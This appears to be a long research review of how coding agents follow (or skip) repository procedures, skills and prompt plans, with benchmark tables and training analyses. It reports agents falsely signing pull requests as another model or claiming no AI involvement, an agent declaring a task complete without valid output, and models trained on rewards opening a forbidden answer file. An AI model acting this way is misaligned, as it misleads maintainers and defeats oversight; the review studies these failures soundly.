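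| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Unaided | 7/30 | 5/30 | 12/30 | 11/30 |
| | Rule quoted | 6/30 | 18/30 | 23/30 | 23/30 |
| Run the required checks | Unaided | 14/26 | 1/25 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| | Rule quoted | 12/26 | 2/26 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| Don't contribute AI-generated work | Unaided | 0/29 | 0/29 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
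| | Rule quoted | 0/27 | 0/29 | 3/30 | 0/30 |

Three of the four agents omitted disclosures largely because they hadn't found the rule. With the rule in context, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 5 compliant runs to 18, and Sonnet 4.6 from 11 to 23. With a vaguer reminder that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's policy, the agents would still have had to look up what the policy required. That reminder helped GPT-5.5 (18 of 30) and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.3-Codex, but not the other two.

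Quoting the rule on required checks in `AGENTS.md` had almost no effect. GPT-5.5 ran the checks in nearly every run with or without the quoted rule, and GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever ran them either way. GPT-5.3-Codex was able to run them, though, and did so in all 27 cases where the researchers replied to a non-compliant submission with a message naming the broken rule. Those submissions came from runs in which `AGENTS.md` did not contain the quoted rule.

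Bans on AI contributions had even less effect. When agents were told after the fact that the project doesn't accept such work and that they should withdraw it, they did so in 13 of 117 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of its 30. A similar rule reserves certain steps for a human, and no agent followed it without help in the 37 valid runs that tested it. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents more readily add a step to their work than abandon it. But obeying a ban meant refusing the user's request for a fix because of a file in the repository, which is a harder conflict than any in Tally's four steps.

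Some agents also made false disclosures. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their pull requests as Claude, a competitor's model, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. The wrong model names would be easy to fix, because the harness has the correct name and could fill it in automatically.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in ordinary projects. They wrote programs to check whether 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex followed individual instructions in the repositories' context files, which these tools load automatically. The average compliance rate was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions they could test. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every commit where they applied, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in only some. The results were more favourable in a controlled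 experiment they cite, in which agents used tools named in a context file far more often than other tools.

The 37.3% figure is rough because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and only 71.3% of a sample of the checking programs correctly implemented their instruction. A common error was to treat an example in the context file as a literal requirement, which would make a compliant commit look like a violation. Other programs were too lenient. But the split into "always" and "never" remains among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% of which still fell into one of those two groups.

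Agents followed instructions about testing less often than instructions about how to write the code (49.2% against 63.6%). Compliance with instructions about the development process averaged 34.0%, but there were 50 of these, and the difference from other categories was no longer statistically significant once the researchers required more commits per instruction. The comparison also left out many procedural instructions because commits don't show whether agents followed them. Running the linter, for example, leaves no trace in a commit, and neither does Tally's step C.

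## Leaving an available procedure unopened

If Tally's maintainers move their four steps from `CONTRIBUTING.md` into a skill, the model learns at the start of every session that the procedure exists. This is an advantage over contributor guides, which agents rarely fetch. But the model still has to choose to open the skill, and in several experiments models usually didn't.

### One action among many

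With the skill installed, the discount fix would begin like this:

1. The harness puts a line into the context: "bugfix: steps for fixing a bug". Any other skills get a line each.
2. The user asks the agent to fix the crash caused by 100% discounts.
3. The model chooses its first action. It could open the skill, but it could also list the files or search the code for "discount".
4. If it opens the skill, the four steps enter the context. If it searches, it gets some code instead.
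5. The model can still open the skill at any later action, but nothing in the loop makes it consider doing so.

Harnesses differ in how the model opens a skill. Claude Code and OpenCode provide a special tool for it, while in Codex and Pi, another open-source harness, the model reads the skill's file with an ordinary command (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, *Skill Roulette*, 2026).

In every harness, the model has to decide whether to open a skill before it knows what the skill contains. "Steps for fixing a bug" describes something a capable model can already do. The model couldn't guess that Tally requires a new file in `changes/`, and that requirement is in the text it hasn't opened. It could therefore reasonably conclude that it needs no help, and its only mistake would be about what this project requires.

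Many real skills give the model even less information. Lee and colleagues cite a sample of skills from public GitHub repositories in which 26.4% had no description for an agent to choose by. They also cite a test on 80,000 skills in which search programs had to pick the right skill for a task. Hiding the skills' full text lowered the programs' accuracy by 37–44 percentage points. Those programs weren't agents, but an agent also has to choose without the full text.

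Tally's maintainers could write a better description, such as "Required for every bug fix: failing test first, then the fix, `make check`, and a changelog file". This shows the model that the project has its own requirements, and it puts most of the procedure in the context even if the model never opens the skill.

### Every audit or none

*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports the most lopsided results. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, so their owners pay for security audits. The study collected 83 audit skills, most of which are step-by-step procedures. The median skill has five stages and six steps. Agents had all 83 skills installed and were given 40 audits containing 120 known vulnerabilities, but they were not told to use the skills.

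| Harness and model | Audits in which the agent opened a skill | Vulnerabilities found without skills | Found with skills installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 40 | 79 | 97 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 of 40 | 47 | 50 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 of 40 | 36 | 41 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 40 | 62 | 64 |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 34 | 32 |
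| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 32 | 29 |

The study attributes the differences mainly to the models' capability, because GPT-5.5 opened skills in every audit and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none, both in Codex. But capability alone can't explain why Opus 4.8 also opened none, since it found more vulnerabilities without skills than any model except GPT-5.5. The harness may matter more than the study suggests, since Opus 4.8 ran only in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 only in Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in three harnesses, but it opened so few skills in any of them that its results could hardly have shown a difference between harnesses.

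Agents may have missed vulnerabilities by leaving the skills unopened. GPT-5.5 found 18 more vulnerabilities with the skills installed, while the totals for the other six combinations changed by between −3 and +5. Opus 4.8 might have gained as much from reading the skills, though the experiment can't show that. Its trajectories still changed measurably once the skills were installed, so a list of names and descriptions may affect how an agent works even if the agent never opens a skill.

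In a much smaller trial, skipping the skill did no harm. Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, built skills that describe how four well-known AI researchers think and installed them in Claude Code with Sonnet 5. Over four engineering tasks for each researcher, the agent opened the skill in 5 of 16 runs (31%, 95% confidence interval 14–56%). It never opened the skill for Richard Sutton. Kassis suggests that an accurate description of Sutton's research agenda may not look relevant to a code review.

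These skills were profiles rather than procedures, and the agent had little use for them. Without any skill, it found 95–97% of the problems that Kassis had planted in the tasks, so by that measure it was right to think it needed no help. An agent could likewise be right that it needs no help to fix Tally's crash and still omit the changelog entry.

A model may leave a skill unopened because it never considered opening it. Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, gave a model one task and one candidate skill at a time and had it choose whether to load the skill. The model loaded it in 98.8% of cases. The tasks were logic problems and medical calculations, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the audits. But it suggests that models readily open a skill when they have to decide whether to, and that in ordinary work they often don't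 consider it.

### Vercel's test of an always-visible index

In January 2026, Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, tested several ways of getting an agent to consult documentation. It published the results in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. The company has an interest in the outcome because the post promotes a command that installs the winning setup in Next.js projects, but its staff had expected skills to win.

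The tasks required functions new in Next.js 16, which were missing from the models' training data.

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A skill containing the documentation | 53% |
| The skill, plus an instruction in `AGENTS.md` to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md` | 100% |

When the agent had no instruction to use the skill, it left the skill unopened in 56% of cases. When told to explore the project first and then invoke the skill, it did so more than 95% of the time. When the instruction said only that it must invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and relied too heavily on the documentation's examples. In one test with that wording, it wrote the web page correctly but missed a required change to the project's configuration. With the "explore first" wording, it got both right.

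The index was an 8-kilobyte list of documentation files and their locations. It let the agent see what documentation existed without first opening a skill, but the agent still had to open the files. Vercel's main explanation for the index's success, that the agent no longer had to decide whether to look anything up, is therefore not quite right. The index also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation over knowledge from training, so the closest comparison is with the skill plus an instruction, which passed 79% of tests against the index's 100%. Vercel doesn't give the number of tests, but all the published pass rates would fit a set of 19, in which case the difference is four tests.

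This test covered reference material, not multi-step procedures. When an agent doesn't know a new function, its code fails, and the failure may prompt it to look for help. An agent that doesn't know Tally's procedure gets no such prompt, because its fix works anyway. Agents may therefore be even less likely to open a procedure than to consult Vercel's documentation, but the test didn't measure this.

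Vercel still recommends skills for workflows that a user starts deliberately, such as upgrading to a new version of Next.js. In Tally, the user could type the skill's command along with the bug report, so the model wouldn't have to decide whether to open the skill. This depends on every user knowing about the skill and remembering to call it. A line in Tally's context file that says "Before fixing a bug, look at the code involved, then open the bugfix skill" doesn't depend on the user, but the model could still ignore it. This line corresponds to Vercel's 79% setup.

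### Tasks that need several skills

The more skills a task needs, the less likely an agent is to open all of them. Lee and colleagues give the example of a task with four relevant skills, each of which the agent opens with a probability of 0.6. If the four decisions are independent and the agent never goes back to a skill it missed, the probability that it opens all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If it opens each skill with a probability of 0.5, the probability of opening all four falls to about 6%.

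However, an agent's decisions to open each skill may not be independent. In the audits, GPT-5.5 opened skills every time and Opus 4.8 never did. In the extreme case where an agent opens either all four skills or none, a rate of 0.6 for each skill gives a 60% chance of opening all four. A project therefore can't use the average rate alone to work out how often its agents will miss part of a procedure.

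*Skill Roulette*, a registered report from November 2026, should provide better data. It contains no results because the researchers published their design before collecting the data. They plan 20,400 trials with Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, each running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In each trial, the agent will get a small task on a simple web server, and the researchers will record whether it opens the matching skill.

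In one set of trials, the researchers vary how much a skill's name and description reveal. For a task about reading the headers of a web request, the name ranges from a meaningless label to "Request header reading", and the description ranges from "None" to an account of what the skill does and when to use it. Other trials test near-duplicate skills, up to 140 installed skills, urgent requests, four tasks in one prompt, and instructions for or against using skills. Under one instruction, the agent must not use skills or tools if it can do the work itself. In another set of trials, which is especially relevant to Tally, the researchers will check whether installing a skill for running tests makes an agent run them when the user hasn't asked for it.

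The study's design limits what its results can show. Before the main trials, the researchers revise the tasks and skills until Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 opens the right skill in 60 out of 60 attempts, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 95%. The starting rate will therefore describe unusually clear matches between tasks and skills, not typical projects. Most conditions have only ten trials for each combination of task, harness and model. Two such conditions will count as different only if their opening rates differ by at least 40 percentage points, so the study could miss smaller effects. The skills contain only generic instructions because the study measures whether agents open them, not whether they follow them.

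### Opened but not followed

An agent can open a skill and still do the work its own way. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this failure separately from the failure to open a skill at all. They used SkillsBench, a set of 86 tasks in areas such as software, data analysis and audio, with skills that language models had written from records of earlier attempts. Whenever an agent loaded a skill, another model turned the skill into a list of instructions and judged whether the agent had followed them. The last column multiplies the two published rates to give the share of all runs in which the agent both loaded a skill and followed it.

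| Model | Opened at least one skill | Followed it, once open | Opened and followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.6% | 44.2% | 19.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 60.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 35.0% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.7% | 75.7% | 72.4% |

Qwen3-235B opened skills as often as Opus 4.6 but followed them less than half as often. A log that records only which skills an agent opened would make the two models look equally reliable.

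In a 3D graphics task, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put its request to load it inside a longer message with its analysis and plan. The environment accepted only one action at a time and rejected the message, so the skill never entered the context. This would count as an unopened skill in the statistics, even though the model had tried to open it. A harness that tolerated the extra text could have prevented this.

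In the other run, the task was to turn essays into an audiobook. The model loaded a skill that listed several ways to generate speech, to try in turn if one failed. The first attempt failed because of a missing file. The model never tried the alternatives and eventually declared the task complete without producing a valid audiobook.

Lin and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score, from 0 to 1, how closely three agents followed their skills at different stages. Qwen3-32B fell from 0.52 just after loading the skill to 0.13 at the end, while Opus 4.6 fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. Sonnet's own runs were among those it judged. The researchers hid the models' names from it, but the scores still depend on one model's reading of each skill.

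The high opening rates here are hard to reconcile with the audits, where a newer Opus model opened nothing in 40 attempts. The skills, tasks and harnesses all differed, so we can't tell from these two studies what caused the gap. The results do show that a model's opening rate in one setting doesn't reliably predict its rate in another.

Agents can also fail after opening a procedure, and weak models and shortcuts don't explain all of these failures. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of runs with skills. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent applied it mechanically, missed one of its conditions, or kept to an assumption that no longer held.

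Tally's maintainers can check the trajectory to see whether the agent successfully read the skill. If it didn't, they can improve the skill's description or add an instruction to the context file. Those changes probably won't help much if the agent read all four steps and still wrote `try_discount.py`.

### Training a model to choose

Another possible remedy is to train the model to decide better which skills to open. It shouldn't learn to open every relevant skill, because some do harm. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 513 pairs of runs, each pair on the same task with and without access to skills. Access turned failure into success in 13.5% of the pairs and success into failure in 8.4%, with no clear effect in the rest. The descriptions of the harmful skills matched the tasks about as well as those of the helpful ones.

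In one harmful case, a user wanted to buy 100 shares at a limit price of $150. The agent opened a skill for placing stock orders, which led it to look up the current price of $227.16. It placed the order at that price and ran out of money. Without the skill, it had used the user's price.

Chen and colleagues' training method, SelSkill, teaches the model from pairs of runs that differ in one decision:

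1. The current model attempts a training task, and the software records how uncertain it is about each next token. The measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. H is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.
2. The software picks the most uncertain points, some just after the model used a skill and some during ordinary work.
3. From each point, it continues the run in two ways with the same history. In one continuation the model has to invoke the skill, and in the other it has to skip it. Both then run to the end of the task.
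4. If only one continuation succeeds, that one is preferred. If both succeed, the shorter one is preferred. If both fail, the software discards the pair.
5. Training makes the preferred continuation more likely and the other less likely, using only the first three turns after the split. This keeps the lesson focused on the decision about the skill.

The training loss for a pair is −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where y⁺ is the preferred continuation and y⁻ is the other one. The term r(y) is the log of the ratio between y's probability under the trained model and its probability under a fixed reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between r(y⁺) and r(y⁻) counts. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from y⁻ to y⁺. SelSkill also trains on pairs of complete attempts, one successful and one failed, because training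 on the local decisions alone gave uneven results.

Chen and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn tasks that require calling software functions.

| | ALFWorld success (Qwen3-8B) | Skill calls per task | BFCL success (Qwen3-14B) | Skill calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 78.9% | – | 14.1% | – |
| Skills, before SelSkill | 75.8% | 2.55 | 18.5% | 0.73 |
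| Skills, after SelSkill | 86.7% | 0.44 | 24.2% | 1.01 |

The trained model used skills much less often on ALFWorld and somewhat more often on BFCL, so it had learned more than a general preference for or against them. Part of the gain came from making valid calls. The share of skill calls that ran successfully rose from 70.9% to 100% on ALFWorld and from 44.0% to 73.5% on BFCL.

Simpler changes to the prompt did worse on ALFWorld. A warning against unnecessary calls lowered success from 75.8% to 71.9%, and so did putting the full text of every skill in the prompt. The second result suggests caution about Vercel's 100%, since text that is always visible can also hurt performance. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a larger one might handle the extra text better.

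A success with a skill doesn't show that the skill helped, so it is essential to compare continuations with and without it. In 240 paired tests by Guo and colleagues, the model answered correctly 227 times with the skill, but in 204 of those cases it also answered correctly without it. It was right only with the skill in 23 cases and only without it in 7. Trained on such pairs, their system loaded skills in 26.3% of new cases and matched the success rate of the model that loaded them in 98.8%.

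Both methods judge a skill by whether it helps complete the task, which would be a problem in Tally. If SelSkill were applied to Tally's bug fixes and a run counted as successful once the crash was gone, the continuations with and without the skill would both usually succeed. The one without it would usually be shorter, because it leaves out the changelog entry and perhaps the new test. SelSkill would therefore train the model to leave the procedure unopened. To avoid this, the measure of success would have to include the steps the maintainers want.

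### The cost of reusing a plan

Whether a stored procedure is worth using is an old question in automated planning, the study of programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Many of these programs kept a library of earlier plans, in the hope that adapting one would take less work than starting again. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) examined whether this hope was justified.

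In Nebel and Koehler's model, a state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, and it makes some facts true and others false. A plan solves a problem if its actions lead from the starting state to one that satisfies the goal. To reuse a plan, a program has to find a suitable one in the library and then modify it. They studied "conservative" modification, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible. The corresponding yes-or-no question is whether there is a plan for the new problem that keeps at least k of the old steps, for a given number k.

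In the worst case, this is no easier than planning from scratch, because when k is zero, nothing has to be kept and the problem is ordinary planning. It can also be harder, because keeping old steps is an extra constraint. Nebel and Koehler proved that for some restricted kinds of problem, a program can find a new plan quickly, but deciding how much of the old one it can keep is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known. This holds even if the old and new goals differ in only one fact.

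Finding a suitable plan also takes work. If the program has to match objects in the old problem to objects in the new one, the matching is NP-hard, and the search can take more work than the reuse saves.

Reusing a plan can still save time. *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* roughly estimates that adapting a stored plan is likely to be faster than planning from scratch if no more than about 40% of the stored plan's actions are unsuitable. The estimate assumes a planner that has b options at each of n steps, so that planning from scratch takes time on the order of bⁿ. A program can also treat the stored plan as what *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* calls a "hint", and ignore it if it doesn't help.

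An agent that sees "steps for fixing a bug" is in a similar position. It can easily plan a fix, it doesn't know how well the stored steps match, and it may lose nothing by ignoring them if only the fix matters. But the theorems describe the worst case for exact planning problems, which a language model doesn't solve when it chooses its next command. The effort involved is also very different. Opening Tally's skill takes one action and adds a few lines to the context, so the effort of retrieval is a poor explanation for leaving it unopened.

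The theory also treats any plan that reaches the goal as a solution. By that standard, the agent's own procedure succeeds, because the steps it left out serve a goal the agent hasn't seen. Nebel and Koehler recognise one case in which keeping the old steps matters in itself, which is when a plan has to change partway through and it is crucial to preserve as much of it as possible, for example to honour earlier commitments. Tally's reviewers are in a similar position because they rely on the same steps each time.

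## Working habits from training that displace the written plan

If Tally's maintainers paste their four steps into `AGENTS.md`, the model has them from its first action, but it may still go straight to the fix. It may have learned its own order of work for fixing bugs during training, which a few lines of text may not override. Liu and colleagues call this learned order an internalised workflow, and much of their experiment tests for it.

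They changed only the plan in the system prompt of one harness, SWE-agent. The standard plan is to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate, the four phases described earlier. The other seven settings delete the plan, drop a phase, add one, swap two, or repeat the plan during the run. (The next section covers repeating the plan as a remedy for long tasks.) Four models worked on 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set.

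The 21,120 trajectories come to ten runs per model and bug, which fits one run in each setting plus two extra runs of the standard plan. If so, most comparisons between settings rest on a single attempt per bug, and agents vary a good deal from one attempt to the next. To allow for this, the researchers rechecked their results on the bugs where a model had the same outcome in all three runs of the standard plan (between 287 and 401 bugs, depending on the model), and the compliance scores hardly changed.

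The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model with 24 billion parameters. All four are small or well over a year old, and current agents handle much longer tasks, so the size of the effects may be different for current agents. In two of the settings, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 and 413 of its runs, often until the harness ended the run. Its low scores there are therefore weak evidence about whether it would have followed the plan.

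### With no plan at all

Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the prompt, leaving only an instruction to change the code so that it met the requirements in the bug report. Devstral-small still started by reading the code, and in most runs it then reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the patch, with some other steps in between. GPT-5 mini worked in a similar order but often didn't reproduce the bug. The two DeepSeek models mostly read the code, patched it and stopped.

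This alone doesn't show a habit from training, because you have to read code before you can sensibly edit it, and many programmers would go through the same phases without having memorised them. The differences between the models are better evidence, because the harness and the prompt were identical. They also match what the models did with the standard plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction even though the plan asked for it. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan (its fidelity was 0.99) but often left phases out. Both DeepSeek models tended to write a reproduction test before looking through the code.

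All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already work in roughly the plan's order without it. It was larger for the DeepSeek models, especially R1, so a plan can help a model even when the model follows it poorly.

Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Most of these were luck, as the numbers fall to 4, 16, 4 and 7 when only bugs with consistent results are counted. In the cases the researchers inspected, the model had followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug, written a wrong test, and then repeatedly tried and failed to make its patch pass.

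These differences can mislead anyone testing a contributor guide. An agent with Devstral-small's habits would probably write Tally's failing test (step A) whether or not the guide mentions it, while an agent with DeepSeek-V3's habits might leave it out either way. If the maintainers try their guide with one model and see step A every time, they can't tell whether the guide caused it until they run the same tasks without the guide.

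### Taking a phase away

The table gives the overall compliance score, which combines coverage, order and fidelity, for five altered plans. The first number in each cell is the average over bugs the model fixed, and the second is the average over bugs it didn't.

| Plan in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction removed | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
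| Validation removed | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Existing tests added at start and end | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Summary added at end | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |

Under the standard plan, agents complied more overall in the runs that fixed the bug. With the altered plans, that link mostly disappeared, except for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini followed two of the altered plans more closely on the bugs it failed to fix.

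With reproduction removed, the plan has three phases, so one extra kind of step lowers fidelity to 3/4 and two lower it to 3/5. Devstral-small averaged 0.53 on the bugs it fixed, so it was typically doing two or three kinds of work that the plan didn't ask for, including reproduction.

GPT-5 mini averaged 0.76, or about one extra kind of step. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that reproduction is part of its internal strategy too. But GPT-5 mini also habitually runs the repository's existing tests, which alone would give nearly the same number. Devstral-small is the clearer case.

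Both models reproduced the bug less often when the shortened plan left out that phase than when they had no plan at all, and they fixed notably fewer bugs. They behaved as if the omission were an instruction to skip the phase. If this holds more generally, a guide that lists only some of the steps may lead an agent to drop others that it would have carried out unprompted.

When validation was removed from the plan, DeepSeek-V3's fidelity fell to 0.87 on the bugs it fixed and 0.84 on the rest, while in the other settings it stayed at 0.97 or above. If each run contained at most one extra kind of step, between half and two-thirds of its runs contained one, and validation is the obvious candidate. This is unexpected because the researchers describe the model as one that tends to skip validation. The results suggest that it often validated anyway, perhaps just by rerunning its reproduction test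 after the patch, which the labelling rules count as validation.

### Keeping the old order

In another setting, the plan told agents to patch the bug first and write the reproduction test afterwards. Devstral-small did not follow this order. On the bugs it fixed, its coverage was 0.99 and its order score was 0.75. An agent that carries out all four phases in the usual order also gets an order score of 0.75, because only three of the four phases then first occur in the prescribed sequence.

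Liu and colleagues conclude that agents override a poor order of steps in favour of one that works better for them. This implies that the model judges the plan, which the scores can't confirm. I expect that a model that weighed each case would sometimes accept the plan's order, for instance on a trivial bug.

 Devstral-small kept its own order in practically every successful run, which looks more like habit.

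The other models' scores are harder to interpret because, under the labeling rule, any new test written after the patch counts as validation. An agent that followed the reordered plan would therefore get no credit for reproduction. It would score 3/4 for coverage, 3/4 for order and about 0.83 overall, while an agent that kept the old order and did everything else right would score 0.91. Unless the researchers changed the rule for this setting, DeepSeek-V3's 0.76 is weak evidence that it disobeyed the plan.

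DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading the code to patching it, as the reordered plan specified. But it also does this without a plan, so the behavior doesn't show whether it was following the plan or its usual habit. It fixed 196 bugs with the reordered plan and 191 with the standard one, and among bugs with consistent results the rates were nearly identical (38% against 38.3%).

### Extra steps at the start and at the end

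Liu and colleagues also added steps that many developers would recommend. In one setting, the agent had to run the repository's existing tests first and again at the end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran these tests without being told to, and their success rates barely changed. DeepSeek-V3, which normally didn't run them, covered less than 60% of the six phases in this plan and fixed noticeably fewer bugs. The researchers think the long test output at the start drew the model into setting up the test environment and away from finding the bug.

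Adding a step at the end of the plan lowered success rates much less. When the plan asked for a summary of the changes before submission, success rates stayed about the same for every model except DeepSeek-R1, which had trouble with formatting. Devstral-small's coverage of 0.99 on the bugs it fixed means it wrote the summary in more than nine out of ten of those runs.

Tally's changelog entry (step D) is the same sort of step, since it comes last and the repair doesn't depend on it. This is mildly encouraging, although the agents in SWE-CC often broke such rules even after reading them. A new rule to run `make check` before editing any code would be riskier. If the maintainers want one, they could make the command print only the failures, so that a model without this habit has less output to read.

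### The same plan on less familiar bugs

On SWE-bench Pro, plan compliance was 13% lower on average across the models and settings. Agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests and often checked their patches with existing tests instead. The DeepSeek models alternated between reading and patching, often without reaching validation.

SWE-bench Verified is an older, much-used benchmark, so models may have seen its bugs, or successful runs on them, in training. Some of their apparent compliance with the standard plan could therefore be memory of how such runs usually go. That would explain a drop in compliance on less familiar bugs, but the drop could also occur because those bugs are harder and the agents get stuck before the last phase. With 31 bugs, chosen because at least one of the four models could solve them, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

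### How copying successful runs could teach a fixed order

The evidence so far is about behaviour. Liu and colleagues didn't train any models, and they describe their account of the causes as speculation. Their account is plausible, though, given how these models are trained.

One common method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect records of successful runs and train the model to predict each action in them. The loss for a run is −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ), where aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything in the context before it, and π is the probability the model gives to that action. Suppose that every run in the collection fixes a bug by navigating, reproducing, patching and validating, and that every prompt contains a plan with those phases in that order. Two rules now predict the actions equally well:

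- Do whatever the plan in the prompt lists next.
- After reading the code, reproduce the bug; after reproducing it, patch.

The loss is the same for both, so training doesn't favour the first. The difference appears only when someone supplies a different plan, as Liu and colleagues did. Developers could avoid the problem by training on many different plans for the same kind of task, each paired with a run that follows it.

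In *LegoEnv* (2026), narrow training data caused a loss of this kind, though the behaviour affected was declining requests. The researchers trained models on simulated tasks in which every request called for at least one change to the data, so there was never a reason to decline. Afterwards, two of the models scored five to eight points lower on a test of recognising requests that the available tools can't serve. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment on a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, the training reward kept rising after the pass rate on other tasks had levelled off.

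### How rewarding results could do the same

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used version, compares each attempt's score with those of the whole group of attempts. The advantage of attempt i is (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores, where rᵢ is the attempt's score.

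Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix Tally's discount crash, each scored 1 if it passes a hidden set of tests and 0 if not. One attempt follows all four of the project's steps and passes. Two others fix the crash, check it with a throwaway script, and pass. The fourth fails. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and the failed one has −1.73, which means the attempt with the changelog entry gets the same credit as the two passing attempts without one.

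Training can still change the habit of writing changelog entries, because a habit can spread or die out through its association with something else that earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation says that the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and relative success. In a small simulation, the researchers kept the reward rule fixed and varied only how traits were related to the quality that the reward measured. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. The researchers also tested the equation on small language models.

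In Tally's case, runs that follow the full procedure take more actions. If longer runs more often hit a limit before they finish, skipping the changelog correlates with success, and training makes skipping more common even though no one penalised changelogs. Training could also make step A more common without anyone asking for it, if writing a failing test first helps the agent find the right fix. This may be how Devstral-small came to rely on reproducing bugs.

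A theoretical argument also explains why a model would end up with one way of working instead of several. In the simplest model of competing strategies, a strategy's share p changes at the rate p(f − f̄), where f is its success rate and f̄ is the average. Suppose two strategies start with equal shares, and one passes 90% of the time while the other passes 80%. The ratio between their shares grows as e^(0.1t), so by t = 50 the second strategy has a share of less than 1%, even though it usually works. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more complicated, random version of this process for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In that version, correct but less general strategies can also receive a negative incentive, and the model tends to abandon them. This result is about strategies for reaching an answer, so applying it to an agent's order of work is an extrapolation.

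### What experiments on rewards have found

The closest thing to a demonstration is an experiment by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, which rewarded only success, the models learned to open it almost every time. So rewarding results can train a model to disregard an instruction that is plainly in its context.

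Goodfire's alternative uses a probe, a very small model that detects patterns in the main model's internal activity, to penalise the main model for getting the answer the wrong way. The company reports that this sharply reduces cheating in models about 1/300th the size of the largest. But the incentive to cheat was much stronger than any in Tally, because opening the file gave the model the answer, whereas leaving out a changelog entry only saves it a little work.

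*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was trained to write mathematical proofs with the help of a textbook, then tested on other kinds of work. It improved at retrieving information and applying new knowledge, but every trained version did worse than the original model at carrying out prescribed procedures, whether it was rewarded only for correct proofs or also for steps such as using tools. The additional rewards didn't prevent the decline, presumably because the rewarded steps weren't part of any procedure in the test. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, a mismatch between proof training and work that depends on following detailed instructions.

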